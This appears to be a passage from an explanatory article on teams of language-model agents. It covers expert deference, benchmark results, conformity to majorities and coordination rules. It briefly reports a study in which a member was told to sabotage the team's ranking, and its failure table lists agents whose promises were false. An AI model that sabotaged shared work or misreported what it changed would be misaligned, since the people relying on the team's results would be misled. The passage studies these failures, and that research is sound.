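
If a team simply averages its members' opinions and all the non-experts agree, its error on an item is

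team error = non-experts' error × (n − 1) / n

where n is the size of the team. Suppose the expert correctly puts an item 13th and everyone else puts it 5th. A team of two would put it 9th, a team of four 7th, and a team of eight 6th. Real teams don't average so mechanically, but those in the study did get worse relative to the expert as they grew from two to four to eight. On the moon task, teams that proposed more compromises also did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better.

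One benefit of averaging is that it seems to limit sabotage. A member that the researchers told to sabotage the ranking did little damage, presumably because the others diluted its influence too.

These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were inexpensive at the time and are now old. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, chosen from a range that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

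| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's abstract describes losses of up to 41.1% relative to the team's expert. That figure compares the team with the last column, the score a perfect judge could get by picking a right answer whenever any member had one. The teams scored within two points of the best single model on four benchmarks and were clearly behind it only on MATH-500. So the evidence that discussion pulls a team below its best member is strong for the older models' ranking tasks and much weaker on these benchmarks.

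The teams also beat a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 28% and the vote scored 14%. This differs from the result for debates among identical models. In a vote among unequal models, weak models count as much as strong ones, but discussion gives a strong model the chance to convince the weak ones. Even when told which member to trust, the teams still scored about 24% below what a perfect judge could have achieved on Humanity's Last Exam.

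### Telling the causes apart

A disappointing final score does not show which of these failures caused it. Reading the logs usually narrows down the possible causes, and one extra experiment can then test the explanation.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Extra experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the post | No agent opened it before submitting | Put the post in every agent's context |
| The report came too late | Readers had little time or few observations left | Show the same post at the start |
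| The tasks were unrelated | The same input gives different results | Give the post to an agent with the sender's task |
| A promise was false or ignored | The finished work lacks the promised change, or conflicts with it | Require the sender to attach the change |
| Agents deferred to a majority | A right answer changed to the peers' wrong one | Show the peers' reasons without their answers |
| The team compromised | The result lies between the expert's answer and the others' | Submit the expert's answer unchanged |

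### Whether stronger models will solve this

Some evidence suggests that weak models cause most of these failures and that better ones may overcome them. In the function experiment, models that did better alone tended to post more, and the three that gained were the three that did best alone. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested teams that have to plan physical tasks together. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained comparatively stable. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports record results in two cooperative games when agents played with unfamiliar partners, and only the most capable models did this well. In Hanabi, a card game in which players can exchange only limited hints, copies of one model scored up to 21.93 out of 25, compared with 17.5 for the best earlier language-model system, though specialized game-playing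 programs still did better.

A model can be good at a task without being good at sharing what it knows. Working alone, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored almost as well as Argon, but they gained almost nothing from the board. Among the 23 open models, the more accurate ones gave in to a wrong majority less often on the two multiple-choice tests, but the number of parameters made no difference.

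The newest models still conform. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence, then told them that ten other participants had chosen a different word. When the other word was one the model sometimes used itself, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often. When its meaning was far from the model's own choice, hearing about the other participants made no difference. Several words could reasonably fill each gap, so the models were not giving up correct answers. This suggests that current models resist a majority that is plainly wrong but may still follow one whose mistake looks plausible.

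Newer models alone have not closed the gap in programming. In May, the CooperBench project (2026) reran its benchmark with GPT-5.5 and let agents copy each other's code. Some pairs ended up with identical changes that implemented one feature and lost the other. Adding a lead agent to merge the work resolved most conflicts, but 87% of the remaining failures were incomplete or broken merges.

Better rules for working together can help without a change of model. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents turn repeated problems into rules that the software enforces, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code. They compared single agents and pairs using the same model on 47 of the CooperBench tasks. A single agent solved 26, ordinary pairs solved fewer, and pairs using Relic solved 28. The two-task lead could easily be chance, but pairs using Relic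 no longer did worse than a single agent. This suggests that some of the failures come from how the agents cooperate and can be fixed without a stronger model.

Stronger models may also have less to gain. Sol and Astra benefited little from their peers once they had 32 observations of their own, and a model that needs fewer observations would reach that point sooner. Better reasoning can't supply a missing fact, or make it easier to verify a stranger's report of that fact.

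Relic's rules also helped agents that had no part in writing them. Du and colleagues gave rules from earlier projects to new teams of GPT-5.6 Terra agents working on a different product, without any of the earlier code or conversations. Teams with no inherited rules scored 25.4% for correct behavior of the finished software. Teams that could read the rules scored 34.6%, and teams that could read them and also had software enforcing them scored 41.2%. Reading the rules accounted for about 9 of the 16 points gained, and enforcing them accounted for the rest.
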